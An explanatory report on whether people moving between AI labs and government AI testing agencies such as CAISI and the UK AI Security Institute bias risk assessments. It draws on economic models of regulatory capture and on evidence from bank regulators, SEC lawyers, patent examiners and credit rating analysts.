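# Does personnel flow between AI labs and security agencies bias risk assessment?

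## Who moves between AI labs and security agencies, and what a biased assessment is

Governments test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge of biological weapons. They recruit many of their testers from the companies that build the models, and some testers later return to work for those companies. In April 2026, the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that does this testing. It reversed the decision within days. According to the department, officials chose another scientist, Chris Fall, while Burns was still onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology, cited a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave after the White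 House learned he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in an open dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

Either choice could have biased the center's judgments. Had Burns stayed, a recent Anthropic employee would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors. With Burns gone, the center lost someone who had worked inside two of the leading developers, and the remaining staff had reason to think that a link to an out-of-favor company could end a career. That gave them a motive to write harshly about such a company, or to avoid praising it. Burns hardly had time to oversee an evaluation, so the episode doesn't show which risk was greater.

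### Entry, exit and the posts in between

The movement of people between a government body and the industry it oversees, tests or buys from is usually called the revolving door. A move from industry into government is an entry, and the reverse is an exit. Britain's counterpart to CAISI, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has relied heavily on entries. While it was still part of its former parent department, UK AISI listed among its leaders Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His move was within government, so it counts as neither an entry nor an exit, though it brought ties of its own.

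A dual role means holding a government post and a company post at the same time. A secondment, in which an employer lends a worker to another organization for a set period, amounts to a dual role if an AI lab lends the worker to a government agency and keeps them on its payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal hiring, and a guest researcher may still be paid by, and mainly loyal to, another organization. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung combines that post with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, but this is not a dual role because Hoover is not a company.

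The kind of move determines when any distortion would appear. Someone who joins an agency from a lab brings existing ties, such as friendships, habits of thought and perhaps shares in the old firm, so any distortion would appear in their work after they arrive. For an official who leaves for a lab, the prospect of the new job would influence their last months or years in government, before anyone outside knows they are moving. Someone who works for both at once has ties to both employers throughout, so distortion could appear at any time.

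### Bodies that test but cannot punish

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties are to sign voluntary agreements with developers, to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and malign influence. Its duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary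 regulation" by foreign governments. This mandate gives the office a stake in how American and foreign models compare, regardless of who works there.

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften findings in deference to the industry, while others expect it to bring the center more prominence and money. The pressure comes from political superiors and would exist even if no one had ever worked for a lab, so a study of personnel flow has to distinguish it from the influence of people moving between labs and agencies.

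UK AISI is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, studies safeguards, and briefs ministers and allied governments. In July 2026 the government moved it from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

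Neither body is a regulator in the ordinary sense. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that carmakers must meet. A bank supervisor can demand documents and impose penalties. UK AISI has no such powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stressed this and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own.

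A lenient regulator leaves evidence, such as a fine it never imposed or a violation an inspector let pass. Evaluators don't impose fines, so their leniency would be in decisions that outsiders can see little of: which tests to run, how hard to push the model, how to word the findings, and whether to publish them.

The testing bodies also differ from intelligence and defense agencies, though they work closely with them. Those agencies gather secret information about adversaries, plan operations, and buy AI systems, so their experience of a company as a supplier affects how they view its hazards. In the spring of 2026 the US defense secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, while the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview. CAISI draws on the intelligence agencies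 to develop its evaluation methods. When the UK government founded its own institute, it argued that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. An assessor may thus have ties to a lab, an intelligence agency, or both.

### What counts as bias

An assessor here means anyone who judges how risky a firm, a product or a threat is, whether a bank examiner, a credit rating analyst or a tester of AI models. Assessment bias is a systematic error in such a judgment, upward or downward, that the assessor's ties cause. A simple decomposition separates it from its neighbors:

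estimate = true risk + assessor's general leaning + effect of ties + random error

Random error averages out over many assessments. Suppose a model would succeed at a hacking exercise in 30% of attempts over the long run. Testers who each run a limited number of trials might report 26%, 33% and 31% without anyone doing anything wrong. The general leaning includes honest disagreement. One tester might adjust the figure upward because they think a determined attacker would get more out of the model than the trials did, while another might leave it unchanged. Testers may also agree on 30% but disagree about whether it is acceptable. These disagreements are hard to resolve in AI because governments have seldom defined how much risk is tolerable. The parliamentary committee put missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British policy.

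Only the third term, the effect of a tester's tie to a firm, is bias in the sense that matters here, and isolating it takes two steps. Suppose a former employee of firm A scores A's model at 22 and firm B's at 30, a difference of minus 8. A tester with no ties scores the same two models at 30 and 32, a difference of minus 2. Taking the difference between each tester's two scores cancels that tester's general leaning, and subtracting the second tester's difference from the first's cancels the real difference between the models. The remaining minus 6 is the estimated effect of the tie, subject to random error.

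Even this figure is the same whether the former employee marked A down or marked B up, and it doesn't show whose scores are right. Someone who built A's model may know that an alarming result came from a flaw in the test, in which case 22 is a better estimate than the outsider's. To tell knowledge from favoritism, a researcher needs to check both scores against a later outcome.

Ties can bias a judgment in several directions. People who discuss the revolving door mostly assume that an assessor will understate the hazards of a past or future employer. The same loyalty could lead an assessor to overstate the hazards of a rival's model, which would help the employer nearly as much when only a few companies are competing. Assessors may also exaggerate a foreign threat, which can serve both labs and security agencies. An alarming account of Chinese AI supports a lab's case for government contracts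 or for restrictions on its competitors, and an agency's case for a bigger budget. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, though by November the center had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. The incentive to exaggerate does not mean that any such assessment is wrong.

An assessor may also overcorrect, judging a former employer too severely out of a grievance or a wish to look independent. Burns's removal would give anyone with a similar résumé more reason to want to look independent. Because excess leniency and excess severity offset each other, the average bias across all assessors can be near zero even when many individual judgments are biased. Researchers therefore have to examine particular pairs of assessor and company.

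People also choose their employers. A researcher who has long thought the dangers of AI overblown may be happier at a lab than one who is very worried about them, and may later carry that opinion into government. The job did not cause the opinion, so under the definition above it is honest disagreement, not bias. An agency that hires mostly from one company would still end up with a slanted set of views, and recusal (standing aside from decisions in which one has an interest) would not correct this.

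### Capture, expertise and information

Researchers have offered three broad accounts of what the revolving door does. One is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The bluntest version is the quid pro quo hypothesis, which holds that officials go easy on a firm in return for a later job there. This does not require an explicit bargain, only that officials expect firms to remember who was difficult. Capture can also happen innocently, when an assessor who has spent years among engineers comes to find their view of the risks natural.

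The expertise hypothesis, which papers also label "human capital", "knowledge" or "schooling", makes the opposite prediction. If companies pay well for skill, an ambitious official has good reason to display it by finding problems that others missed. Both agencies and firms gain competence from the people they hire. UK AISI's record fits the premise. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with drawing top technical talent into government at lower salaries than industry pays, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. This shows that the institute attracted able people and found flaws, but not whether those people examined every company equally rigorously.

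On the third account, the revolving door is mainly a way for knowledge and contacts to move from one employer to the next. A tester who came from a lab knows where that lab's models tend to break, and a former official who now works at a lab knows which tests the government runs and whom to call about them. Whether this helps or harms the public depends on who uses the information and for what.

The accounts lead to different expectations about the records that moves leave behind.

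| Account | Before an exit | After a move |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials judge likely future employers more mildly than later outcomes justify, and the mild ones get the jobs | The connected firm gets better treatment with no improvement in its conduct or products |
| Expertise | Officials bound for industry are more accurate, and often tougher; the accurate ones get the jobs | The agency's judgments improve after an entry; the firm's real risks fall after it hires an official |
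| Information channel | No particular change | The firm does better on procedures the official knew, and no better on unfamiliar ones; an agency puts sharper questions to an entrant's old firm |

All three can be true at once, even of one person. A tester hired from a lab might find a flaw that others would have missed, describe it more gently than an outsider would, and learn things about the government's methods that a later employer would pay for. A study of this tester would find capture if it measured only the wording, and expertise if it counted only the flaws. Many results also fit more than one row of the table. When the government treats a firm better after the firm hires a former official, the official may have called in favors, fixed the firm's problems, or just explained how to fill in the forms.

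### Why banks and weapons makers are the nearest comparison

AI testing bodies have existed only since 2023, and few people have moved through them. Finance and defense have decades of records on thousands of careers. In finance, many judgments can also be checked against later outcomes, such as whether a borrower rated as safe defaults or a bank that passed its examination fails. Researchers need such outcomes to tell a lenient assessor from a well-informed one. Defense resembles AI in that officials buy from the companies they assess, much of the evidence is secret, and a few large companies dominate the market.

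AI testing is voluntary, which limits what we can learn from these fields. A bank cannot turn its examiner away, whereas UK AISI depends on the labs' goodwill for access to unreleased models. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. A government caused the interruption, not an offended company, but it showed how easily access can stop. An evaluator who fears losing access has a reason to be lenient even if they aren't considering a job in industry. Estimates from banking don't capture this pressure because bank examiners have legal powers.

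AI also has only a handful of employers at the frontier. NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships, and that short list covers much of the American industry. A bank examiner who has offended one bank can apply to hundreds of others, and can step aside from one bank's examination with little disruption to the agency. If five companies build nearly all the AI models worth testing, an evaluator who steps aside from testing a former employer and a likely future one gives up two-fifths of the work. Having so few employers could strengthen an evaluator's motive to please them, since each is a large share of the job market, or weaken it, if rival labs compete for testers known for finding what others miss. It also makes any bias harder to measure, because with only a few companies and a few dozen moves, there is little to compare a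 single assessor's judgments with.

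## What economic theory predicts about assessors with outside careers

Since the 1970s, economists have modeled how industry influences its overseers, and many of their models include officials who hope for an industry job. Some models predict that this hope makes officials lenient, others that it makes them work harder. The predictions differ mostly because of different assumptions about what an official can hide and what a future employer can see.

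### What an industry can offer

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and resources, including campaign money and jobs for party workers. Only the state can coerce people, and it can use that power to subsidize an industry, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes or fix prices. A few firms share the benefit, so they have an incentive to organize, while millions of people share the cost and each has little reason to look into it. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. In one test, he examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold back a new competitor. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long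 enough that trucks took little of the railroads' business, and where the roads were good.

A critic writing in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, objected that the words "as a rule" claim far too much. Stigler's article also describes a bargain between industries and politicians, and hardly mentions the assessors who gather the facts. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it has become the standard reference for the idea. Stigler does discuss careers when he guesses that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can send business to a lawmaker's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a lawmaker who was a physician.

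*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a monopoly firm, an agency that gathers facts about it, and a Congress that sets the firm's terms. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency sometimes finds out, and can then either prove the truth to Congress or pretend that it learned nothing, but it cannot invent evidence. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps an extra profit, R, so it would like the agency to stay quiet.

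The firm can offer cash, a future job, friendship, campaign money for the agency's political masters, or simply an end to public complaints about the agency. All of these are inefficient ways to pay someone. Giving the official a dollar's worth of benefit costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ covers legal risk and other waste. The firm can therefore offer benefits worth at most R / (1 + λ), and Congress can outbid it by paying the agency for hard evidence:

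reward for evidence ≥ R / (1 + λ)

If silence is worth $1 million to the firm and a dollar of benefit costs it $2 to deliver, a reward of $500,000 is enough. Rewards cost tax money, so Congress also reduces R by moving high-cost firms closer to plain cost reimbursement, which leaves less profit for a low-cost firm that imitates them. In the end an investigator would find no favors changing hands, but the public still pays for the threat of collusion through the rewards and the weaker incentives to cut costs.

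Laffont and Tirole also found that opposing interests don't necessarily cancel out. Because the agency can only hide information, groups that gain from hiding have more power than groups that gain from disclosure. In one version of the model, residents near a polluting plant want low output, and output is lower when Congress is poorly informed, so both the residents and the firm benefit from the agency's silence. Something similar could happen in AI testing if a lab wanted to avoid embarrassment over a flaw and an intelligence agency wanted to keep it for its own use.

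The model assumes that the agency's budget fixes its chance of finding the truth. An AI evaluator has more control over that chance, because a tester who would rather find nothing can stop looking early.

### Careers that reward effort

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, modeled an official who chooses how hard to work. An official who studies an industry in the hope of joining it may become better at regulating it. According to the expertise hypothesis, tough regulation can also show potential employers the official's skill.

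Che also argued that a government may gain by tolerating some collusion, because an official who hopes to sell silence must first find something worth hiding, and some of the attempted deals fall through. In an invented example, an official with no chance of a deal finds a hazard in 20% of inspections and reports them all. With the chance of a deal, the official works harder and finds a hazard in 50%. If half the deals fail, the government hears of a hazard in 25% of inspections, which is better than 20%. If only three in ten fail, it hears of a hazard in 15%. The government therefore gains only if the official's effort rises a lot and deals often break down. Even when half the deals fail, the official and the firm hide hazards found in another 25% of inspections.

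*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) describes how the revolving door can be beneficial by supporting cooperation over time. A utility that builds an expensive plant risks having the regulator cut its prices once the money is spent. When managers and regulators serve limited terms that end together, the utility has very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and the prospect of regulators moving to the firm can strengthen that incentive, provided that each side's behavior depends on what happened before. This improves the industry's performance, which is different from making assessments more accurate. Still, the model is a reason not to treat every sign of goodwill between an agency and a company as corruption, especially where the agency needs voluntary access.

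*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) describes a less flattering variant of the expertise hypothesis, called "regulatory schooling," in which officials favor complicated rules because firms will later pay for people who understand them. This makes the rules needlessly complex, though the officials responsible may look strict. Brezis (2013) modeled a related asset called bureaucratic capital, which consists of a regulator's knowledge of the rules and their loopholes and good relations with lower-ranking staff. Regulators profit from it after they leave. In equilibrium they create too much of it, which Brezis concluded slows economic growth. An AI testing body would have the same problem if its procedures became so intricate that a company needed a former evaluator to get through them.

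If firms reward leniency, as the quid pro quo hypothesis holds, fewer officials should leave for industry while enforcement is intense. If firms reward knowledge of the rules, as the schooling hypothesis holds, more people should enter government at such times to learn the rules, and more should leave to sell what they know. Lucca and colleagues found the schooling pattern among American bank regulators but did not consider it conclusive. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (ProMarket, 2023) describes a study whose results are more consistent with quid pro quo. Federal regulators who kept their outside options open pursued fewer enforcement actions and made many rules cheaper to comply with.

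### Why a job can work where a bribe fails

Brezis and Weiss (1997) described an official's later job with a firm as an implicit bribe if it pays more than the official could earn elsewhere. But by the time the official leaves government, the firm already has its favorable decision, so it is unclear why it would still pay.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm that rewards a former official with a job is paying for the next official's cooperation. In their model, a firm repeatedly asks for permission to produce something. Permission is worth G to the firm, but with probability q the product is unsafe and would do damage greater than G. A new official examines the product each time and obtains proof if it is unsafe. In a share 1 − η of those cases, the official can hide the proof at a personal cost c. The firm may then hire the official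 and pay a premium b over what other employers in the industry would offer.

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm has no reason to pay a premium. Experts foresee this and report honestly. If the meetings continue, a firm that breaks its promise loses the cooperation of every later expert, so it will pay as long as

(1 − δ)b ≤ δ[q(1 − η)G − (1 − qη)b]

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures the firm's patience, or how much it values the next period relative to the present one. On the left is the cost of paying now. The bracket on the right contains the average gain from hidden hazards in each later period, minus the premiums. The firm has to pay those after every clean report, including honest ones. Solving for b gives the largest premium that experts have reason to believe in:

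b = δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

Capture becomes possible once the premium the firm can credibly promise exceeds c, the expert's cost of hiding a hazard. De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate their results with q = 0.5, η = 0.8, G = 20 and c = 0.5. With those values, capture becomes possible once patience exceeds about 0.23. At a patience of 0.9, the firm can credibly promise a premium of 2.8, more than five times c.

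An unspoken promise of a bribe would not work in this way. The firm has to keep bribes secret, so the next expert can't tell whether the last one received anything, and the firm gains nothing by keeping its word. Jobs are public, so officials can see which colleagues got hired. Because nobody has to discuss terms and the firm can defend a job in court as a reward for skill, rules against bribery catch little of this.

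Frontier AI testing seems to fit the economic model in that the same few labs submit one AI model after another and evaluators can see where their colleagues go. It is less clear that a hazard would stay hidden. De Chiara and Schwarz note that capture becomes harder if the truth may come out later and the firm could then lose its permission or the expert their reputation. The public does a great deal of unofficial testing by using a released model, and will quickly find some flaws, but perhaps not those that only a hostile government would know how to exploit.

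As a remedy, De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban to a blanket one. Under a conditional ban, only experts who have reported evidence against the firm may take jobs in the industry. This removes the reward for silence, preserves some of the benefit of moving expertise into firms, and gives experts a reason to search harder for evidence. The paper also notes that experts might fabricate evidence to extort firms, and that a firm might neglect safety to improve its chances of being allowed to hire the expert. The rule also requires reports that are clearly favorable or unfavorable. An AI evaluation that found a model harmless in biology but alarming at hacking would be hard to classify.

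### When reporting a hazard pays

The prospect of an outside job can give an assessor reasons both to report a hazard and to stay silent. In an invented example, an evaluator finds a hazard in a company's AI model and must decide whether to report it. An outside job would be worth $2 million more to the evaluator than staying in government. Reporting the hazard raises the chance of an outside offer by 3 percentage points because it shows skill, but lowers it by 5 points because it loses goodwill. The net drop of 2 points is an expected loss of $40,000.

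That calculation assumes that all five possible employers take offense, each accounting for 1 point of lost goodwill. If only the tested company takes offense, the evaluator loses 1 point of goodwill and reporting brings a net gain of 2 points, or an expected $40,000. The gain from reporting and the loss of goodwill balance when three of the five employers are offended. With ten equally likely employers and only one offended, the goodwill loss would fall to half a point.

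The 3 points for skill depend on employers seeing the work. Suppose the report is secret, so that only the tested company knows who found the hazard, and the company resents the finding more than it admires the skill. The evaluator then loses 1 point of goodwill and gains nothing for skill, an expected loss of $20,000. Secrecy can therefore make an evaluator more lenient even when there are plenty of other employers.

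The direction of the bias therefore depends on how many employers there are, how many of them would hold a grudge, how visible the skill is, and whether employers can recognize good work. If they can't tell a real hazard from a false alarm, anyone who reports something frightening earns the same 3 points, and the bias is toward overstating risk. A competitor of the tested company may welcome the report whether or not the hazard is real, which would strengthen the temptation to exaggerate.

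### Influence without a job offer

Everyone in these models responds to money, but Kwak (2013), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that an industry can get its way without offering any. According to ProMarket's account of the chapter, officials are more inclined to accept a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group or as having high status. On this view, banks won over federal agencies before the financial crisis partly by persuading them that deregulation was good for the public. Material self-interest may also be at work.

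Cultural capture should affect officials who stay in government as well as those who leave, and cooling-off periods would do little to prevent it. It also doesn't necessarily make evaluators lenient. If an evaluator most admires the lab researchers who are most worried about AI, sharing their outlook could raise the evaluator's risk estimates.

Cultural capture is hard to test for because, as Kwak acknowledged in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), regulatory decisions have many causes and data on officials' social lives are scarce. In his *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from ideology. Comparing an official's judgments of familiar and unfamiliar firms helps somewhat, because ideology should affect both equally.

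In *Revolving Doors*, Jabotinsky (2021) uses similar psychology to argue that moves from industry into government are more worrying than moves the other way, although people tend to see the former as public-spirited and the latter as suspect. Former officials still identify with the agency, at least for the first few months, and care what their old colleagues think. They have also seen firms get into trouble for breaking rules, and they keep the habits they learned in office, so they should make their new employers more careful. People who enter government from industry bring its loyalties and habits, along with memories of regulators getting in the way, and may favor industry without noticing. Jabotinsky would therefore impose cooling-off periods on people entering government, and thinks that imposing them on those leaving may do more harm than good.

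Part of the usual worry is that officials go easy on a firm before they leave. The argument about exits doesn't address this, because it concerns the habits people take to a new job. Jabotinsky addresses it elsewhere by claiming that employers want tough and knowledgeable officials, but that is the expertise hypothesis again and depends on the conditions in the example above. The psychology can also have the opposite effect. A researcher who watched a lab's model behave dangerously might overestimate such hazards after joining an agency. A former official can use friendships with old colleagues on behalf of the new employer, a risk that Jabotinsky acknowledges.

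The evidence that De Chiara and Schwarz review is mixed. Brazilian health officials who later joined suppliers had paid lower prices while in office, whereas hiring officials from suppliers was associated with larger and more expensive purchases from the connected firm. Both findings fit Jabotinsky's thesis. However, American patent examiners granted more patents, and apparently weaker ones, to the law firms that later hired them. Jabotinsky says the thesis still needs testing. It gives good reason to watch hires from industry as closely as departures to it, but not to stop worrying about departures.

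The hypotheses differ most clearly in when they expect an assessor's behavior to change, and toward whom.

| Hypothesis | Before exit | After exit | After entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quid pro quo | Milder reports on likely employers, especially firms that deal with the agency often | The firm pays lenient officials more than their skills are worth, and their successors notice | No change unless the entrant hopes to return to industry |
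| Expertise | More effort and tougher reports, where employers can see and judge the work | The firm gains real competence | The agency finds more hazards, at the entrant's old firm and elsewhere |
| Schooling variant | More complicated rules and procedures | The firm copes better with those rules, without necessarily becoming safer | More people enter when rules are expanding, in order to learn them |
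| Cultural capture | Milder reports on familiar or admired firms, whether or not the official ever leaves | Old colleagues remain receptive to the former official's views | The entrant sees risks as the old firm does, even with no wish to return |
| Jabotinsky's reversal | Tougher, better-informed work, because employers value it | The firm complies more carefully at first, and less so as old loyalties fade | Unwitting leniency toward the industry, greater after a long career there |

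## How assessors in finance and patents judged firms before leaving for industry

If officials go easy on firms in return for jobs, their judgments should soften before they leave. Economists have looked for this by matching the past decisions of bank regulators, securities lawyers, patent examiners and credit rating analysts with the jobs those people took next. They mostly found that people who left for industry had been at least as tough or as accurate across all their work as colleagues who stayed. But they mostly found favoritism when they looked at how people had treated the particular firm that later hired them. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may do good work in general but favor one company.

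### Tough enforcers who moved to industry

Lucca and colleagues used 34,064 online résumés of people who had worked for American bank regulators to trace their moves into and out of government from 1988 to 2013. To gauge toughness, they counted the most severe public orders that each federal agency issued in each state and year, such as orders restricting a bank's growth and terminations of its deposit insurance. When an agency was issuing many of these orders, slightly more of its staff left for the private sector, whereas the quid pro quo hypothesis predicts that fewer would. Moves into regulation rose too, by about six times as much. The same was true when they compared states in the same year, so national recessions can't explain it.

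The finding makes it unlikely that banks as a group shun people from tough agencies. It is weak evidence about individuals, because the economists did not match each regulator's decisions with the bank that later hired them. An examiner who had spared one bank could have joined it in the same year that colleagues cracked down on others, and the totals would look the same. Banks facing severe orders also need staff who understand those orders, no matter how lenient the new staff were as regulators.

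Regulators with a graduate degree also stayed about two years less than others, and the median stay was six years. If leavers did better work than stayers, that may be because industry hires able people, rather than because the hope of an industry job changed how anyone behaved.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) linked 336 individual lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, to the cases they had worked on. These were 284 civil suits over misleading company accounts, which the SEC filed between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms. The researchers judged how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the suit, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They did not use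 wins and losses because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean anything from a near-surrender by the SEC to full payment by the company.

Lawyers who left for law firms had been about as tough as lawyers who stayed at the SEC or took other jobs, except that they collected more in cases that produced any damages. The evidence of toughness was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended companies against the SEC. The median lawyer who left for a law firm joined one that had defended a single case in the sample. When the new firm had defended one more case, damages had been 28% higher, criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and a charge against the chief executive 7.4% more likely, though the last difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

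So the law firms with the most use for SEC experience tended to hire tough enforcers, as the expertise hypothesis predicts. But vigorous enforcement costs companies money and brings more work to the law firms that defend them, so a law firm has less reason than a bank or an AI lab to resent a tough official. Also, none of the 336 lawyers joined a law firm they had opposed in one of these cases, so the study can't show how lawyers behave toward a firm that is about to hire them.

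A few subgroups did show signs of rent seeking, which here means currying favor with possible employers. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, had fewer cases with criminal proceedings than the general pattern would predict. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged fewer chief executives. Damages were lower when the defending law firms employed many former SEC lawyers. Each of these signs appeared in only one of the three measures of toughness. The researchers ran about fifteen such tests, so one or two of the signs could be due to chance.

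### Cases that never reached court

The SEC does not disclose which investigations it drops. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so most safely before charges were filed, and a study of lawsuits would miss the favor. deHaan and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They also described a 2011 report by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that blamed the revolving door for lax oversight in several well-known cases, including those of Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, and Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. Former SEC staff had opportunities to ask for favors. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the watchdog group counted 789 notices in five years in which former staff disclosed plans to represent outside companies before the agency.

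The researchers tried to test indirectly whether leniency led to dropped cases. The SEC can hardly avoid filing charges over a heavily publicized scandal, so a lawyer inclined to leniency would have to show it later, in milder penalties. They found no milder penalties in the most publicized cases. The test is weak because publicity also makes leniency riskier at every stage. Most of the lawyers in the sample also probably worked in the trial unit, which takes over once the SEC has decided to sue. The study doesn't cover the other staff who handled most of the investigations.

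Even in cases the SEC did bring, higher damages show that a lawyer was tough, but the lawyer may still have been wrong. Kempf (2017) points out in *The Job Rating Game* that nobody knows how harsh a legal case should ideally be, which makes it hard to tell skill from bias. A lawyer who brought excessive charges against companies to build a reputation would look excellent by this measure.

### Favors for the firms that did the hiring

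Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years at the US patent office earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a former examiner with a law degree can start at as much as $160,000 in a law firm. Examiners and law firms know each other's names because the cover sheet of their correspondence lists both. Supervisors must approve a junior examiner's decisions but rarely look at them closely.

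Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched decisions on just over a million patent applications with the examiners' later employers. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist group roughly at random, so examiners could not help a law firm by picking out its easiest applications. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted it between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents. The 12.6% figure is equivalent to about 8.5 percentage points, and the average grant rate was 63%. It comes from the strictest comparison, which compares an examiner's decisions on the future employer with the same examiner's decisions on other firms, and adjusts for how often each firm succeeds with other examiners.

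Examiners rarely know far in advance which firm will hire them, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at likely employers. Examiners granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other law firms in the same ZIP code as the one they eventually joined. They also favored firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The favoritism toward future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Admiration for a law firm's work would not explain that difference.

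The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents. Citations are only a rough check on the examiner's decision, because they measure an invention's influence, not whether it met the legal standard. Examiners also usually make applicants narrow their claims, which adds an average of 65 words to the shortest independent claim. Future employers added about 12 to 14 fewer words than that.

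The patents that the same examiners granted to other firms received 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. They may have been better examiners than those who stayed, except when reviewing applications from likely employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann were cautious about interpreting this difference, but they thought it should make regulators hesitate before restricting examiners' later careers. A restriction might lead talented people to avoid the patent office, or examiners to put in less effort.

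Credit rating analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to default, have shown similar favoritism. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who went to work for companies they had rated inflated the ratings of those companies, but not of the others they covered. The study used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. If an analyst normally rated a company one step above the benchmark, but two steps above it shortly before taking a job there, the extra step would be the estimated inflation.

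Cornaggia and colleagues found that the inflated ratings became less informative when compared with market-based measures of credit quality. If analysts had raised the ratings because close contact with a company revealed real strengths, the ratings should have become more informative. The effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

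The study's main weakness is that it covers only analysts who joined a company they had rated. American law began to require disclosure of such moves after the financial crisis. The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy* reported 82 of them since 2006 from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from Standard & Poor's (S&P), the three main agencies. The study would miss any careful work by analysts who may have been careful throughout and then left for companies they had never rated.

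Assessors can favor a potential employer with pessimism as well as optimism. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) examined stock analysts' forecasts of banks' profits. When a bank might one day hire them, analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast helps the bank because its actual profit is then more likely to beat expectations. The same analysts showed no such pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them, and those with the most biased forecasts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. Averaging the year's forecasts might have hidden the bias because the early optimism could offset the later pessimism.

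### Judgments that time can check

Credit rating analysts are a closer match to AI evaluators than lawyers or patent examiners are. A credit rating is a forecast that researchers can check later, and AI evaluators make similar forecasts when they estimate how much a model would help an attacker. The two groups also work under similar conditions. Rating agencies can't fine anyone and rely on the issuer for information, and their analysts meet the issuer before proposing a rating. Issuers pay for their ratings, though, whereas taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI.

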